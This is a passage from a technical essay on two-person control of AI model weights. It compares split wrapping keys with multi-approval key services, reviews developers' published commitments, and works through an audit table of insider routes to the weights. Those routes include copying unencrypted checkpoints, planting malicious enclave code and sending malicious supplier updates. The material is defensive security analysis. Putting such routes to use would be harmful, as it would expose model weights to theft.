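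Thiergart and colleagues require encryption devices from two different suppliers, one behind the other, on every link between buildings, so an attacker has to defeat both. For a 3-of-5 split, the developer needs three suppliers rather than two, as with the code that checks attestation statements. The developer should also stagger updates so that no more than two custodians install one in the same week, which gives somebody time to notice a bad one. NIST cautions in its text for this control that diversity adds complexity and can lead to mistakes, and a small team may struggle to maintain three different programs.

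### Three shares or two approvals

A developer can get two-person control without splitting the wrapping key, by keeping it in a KMS that unwraps a data key only after two employees have approved the request.

The best argument for splitting the key is that the quorum then doesn't depend on any single system applying a rule correctly. If the key is kept whole, the approval requirement is only as reliable as the service that counts the approvals, as in the example of the stolen AWS account.

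Approval rules work better in daily use. Each approval can name one file, one recipient and one period of time, and no machine outside the service receives the wrapping key. The service records every decryption in a single log, with the names of those who approved it. There are no shares to lose, and when an employee leaves, the developer only has to remove a name.

| | Wrapping key split 3-of-5 and rebuilt for use | Whole key, two approvals per use |
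|---|---|---|
| One administrator changes a policy | gets one share | can open everything, unless policy changes also need two people |
| The key service has a serious bug | exposes one share, if the custodians run different software | may open everything |
| After a legitimate request | the combiner has the wrapping key | the recipient has one data key |
| A participant leaves | new shares for everyone | one name removed |
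| The key service closes down | three custodians can still rebuild the key | the weights stay encrypted unless the key has a backup |

The number of people who may approve a request matters as much as the approval mechanism. If a thief has a 2% chance each year of gaining control of any one person, as assumed earlier, and any two of ten engineers can approve a request, the chance that the thief controls at least two of them is about 1.6% a year. That is roughly 200 times the 0.008% chance for three of five custodians. Splitting the key so that any two of ten people could reassemble it would be just as weak. In practice, approval rules tend to have larger pools than key splits do, because work stops when the approvers are on holiday.

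An approval rule is a reasonable choice for a model that many servers load every day, if changing the rule takes as many people as approving a use of the key. Splitting the key is better for an archive, or when the developer doesn't want to trust a single provider. Threshold decryption has most of the advantages of both.

#### Dual authorisation in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues allow their dual-authorisation control, AC-3(2), to be met with either "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows". They justify the control by the limits of the background checks a private company can carry out.

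The developer decides which commands need two people, with emphasis on those that involve the weights or the keys protecting them. The control's literal wording would allow an approval rule that one administrator can switch off. To prevent this, the developer should also require two people for changes to the rule itself.

At least one participant in any operation on the weights must also be a custodian with the highest of the draft's five levels of vetting. A plain 3-of-5 split can't guarantee this, because all shares count equally and three people from lower levels could rebuild the key. One solution is to write the key as a sum of two random-looking numbers. For example, the secret 42 is 60 + 79 modulo 97. Every top-level custodian gets 60 and every operator gets 79, so one person from each group can rebuild the key, but the operators can't do it alone even if all of them conspire. An approval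 system can enforce the same requirement with one line of policy.

### What developers publish about two-person control

RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and keeps all keys in a key management system. Two-person control of code and copies starts at SL3. At SL5, nobody may interact with the system alone. Some of the experts RAND interviewed said that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible.

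AI developers' own documents describe approval rules:

- Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes two-party authorisation among the measures against thieves who don't work for a state. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the accompanying announcement, the rule covers access to model weights and is one of more than 100 controls. The company's August 2026 risk report still lists it.
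- OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, gives multi-party approval as an example of its access controls for unreleased weights, alongside encryption, multi-factor authentication and detailed logging.
- In its security approach for partner countries, OpenAI promises that no individual or organisation will get access to its models without its direct approval. That promise doesn't specify how many people at OpenAI have to agree.

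*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models a generic frontier AI company and assumes that access to its most sensitive assets requires several people. The assumption draws partly on documents that these companies publish, so it is better evidence of what they now commonly claim than of what they do.

"Two-party authorization" and "multi-party approval" are also loose terms. An outsider can't tell from them whether the person making the request counts as one of the parties, who can suspend the rule, or whether the key is whole or split, and so can't work out how many people a theft would take.

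A checklist can also miss a way round the quorum. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists six controls for the weights of a deployed model, covering encryption, role-based access and storage on secure servers. An installation that lets one authorised administrator decrypt everything would pass all six.

### The objection that running weights are readable anyway

Splitting the key does little to protect a running model from a thief who controls the server, because that thief can copy the model without the key. If any server operator can copy the weights alone, the developer should fix that before adding key custodians.

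But most people in a company don't control those servers, and most stored copies of the weights aren't running. Retired models, backups and checkpoints may far outnumber the models in service, and a split key protects all these idle copies as long as they are encrypted and nobody has kept the data key.

The two thefts also differ in speed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a single compromised insider could take years of research in minutes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy a terabyte from ordinary cloud storage in about 13 minutes, and an insider who can decrypt it without anyone else then has the model. An insider on a running server has to move the same terabyte out under any limit on outbound traffic, which can take months.

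Splitting also makes it harder to recruit insiders. RAND notes that a foreign intelligence service can pretend to be whatever organisation the employee sympathises with, and can also use bribes or threats. Suppose each person it approaches has a 10% chance of agreeing. If five employees can each decrypt alone, the chance that at least one agrees is 41%. If the recruiter needs three of the five, the chance falls to 0.9%, and anyone who refuses may report the approach to the security team. These figures assume that the employees decide independently, which is less likely if several are threatened at once.

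### An audit of one installation

Suppose a developer has split a wrapping key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. Two shares are with custodian programs in two cloud accounts, and the other three are on three managers' company laptops. The combiner runs in an enclave, and outbound traffic from the servers is capped at 1 megabit per second.

The auditor lists every route to the weights and, for each, finds the smallest group of people who could complete all its steps with their current permissions. A person who can do several steps counts once, and someone the thieves only need to deceive doesn't count. The auditor assumes the thieves already have the encrypted file, because many people can read the storage that holds it, and encryption should make that access harmless.

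| Route to the weights | Who can do it now | People needed now | Repair | People needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the key as intended | any three custodians | 3 | none | 3 |
| Take the shares of both programs and one manager | the engineer who runs both cloud accounts, and a manager | 2 | separate administrators and login systems | 3 |
| Record the shares on the laptops | either of two device administrators | 1 | smartcards with their own PIN entry | 3 |
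| Use a data key kept for restarts | any of eight server operators | 1 | delete it and re-encrypt the weights | 3 |
| Copy an old training checkpoint | any of 60 researchers | 1 | encrypt or delete all checkpoints | 3 |
| Get the custodians to accept a leaking enclave program | the build administrator | 1 | custodians' owners rebuild the program | 2 |
| Send the custodians a malicious update | any of three engineers at the only supplier | 1 | three suppliers, each handling at most two shares | 2 |
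| Copy the weights from a running server | any of the eight server operators | 1 | confidential mode, checked by attestation | 2 |
| Attach an interposer to a server | any two technicians | 2 | a third person must approve entry | 3 |

One person could take the weights alone by any of six routes, although the developer describes this as a three-person system. The server operator's route is the slowest, because copying out two terabytes at the permitted rate would take about 185 days unless a network engineer raised the limit. Copying a checkpoint is the easiest, because the limit doesn't cover the researchers' storage.

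The auditor should also report how many people can get round the quorum alone, which here is 74. If each has an independent 0.5% chance a year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account, the chance that at least one does is about 31%. The 0.5% is invented, but the risk grows with the number of people, so the developer should start with the researchers' storage, where encrypting or deleting the checkpoints removes 60 of the 74.

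After all the repairs, two dishonest people are still enough to get round the quorum. Twelve engineers at this company may change the enclave's code, and each change needs an author and one reviewer. If both are dishonest, they can add a few lines that leak the key or the weights. The custodians' owners rebuild the program from the same malicious code, so they get the expected measurement and approve it. The change in confidential mode doesn't help either, since the accelerators run what the approved program sends them. Requiring two reviewers besides the author would raise the number to three with little extra work.

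The suppliers are the other weak point. A limit of two shares per supplier stops any one of them from rebuilding the key, but any two together handle at least three shares, so one dishonest engineer at each is enough. An attack would need three suppliers only if the developer used five with one share each, which few companies could maintain. Installing different suppliers' updates a few weeks apart is more realistic, because somebody may find the first malicious update before the second arrives.

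For server rooms, the repair follows RAND's SL4, under which neither one person nor a pair may reach the protected machines without further approval.

With the same 0.5% chance per person, and three engineers at each supplier, the yearly chance that some pair can steal the weights is about 0.2%. The repairs therefore reduce the risk more than a hundredfold, although theft still takes two people rather than the three that the key split suggests. The auditor's report should give the number as two and name both remaining routes. It should also be dated, because a single new permission can bring the number back to one. RAND recommends giving outside testers an employee's credentials to find out what an insider could do. The developer can repeat the restart test itself every month.
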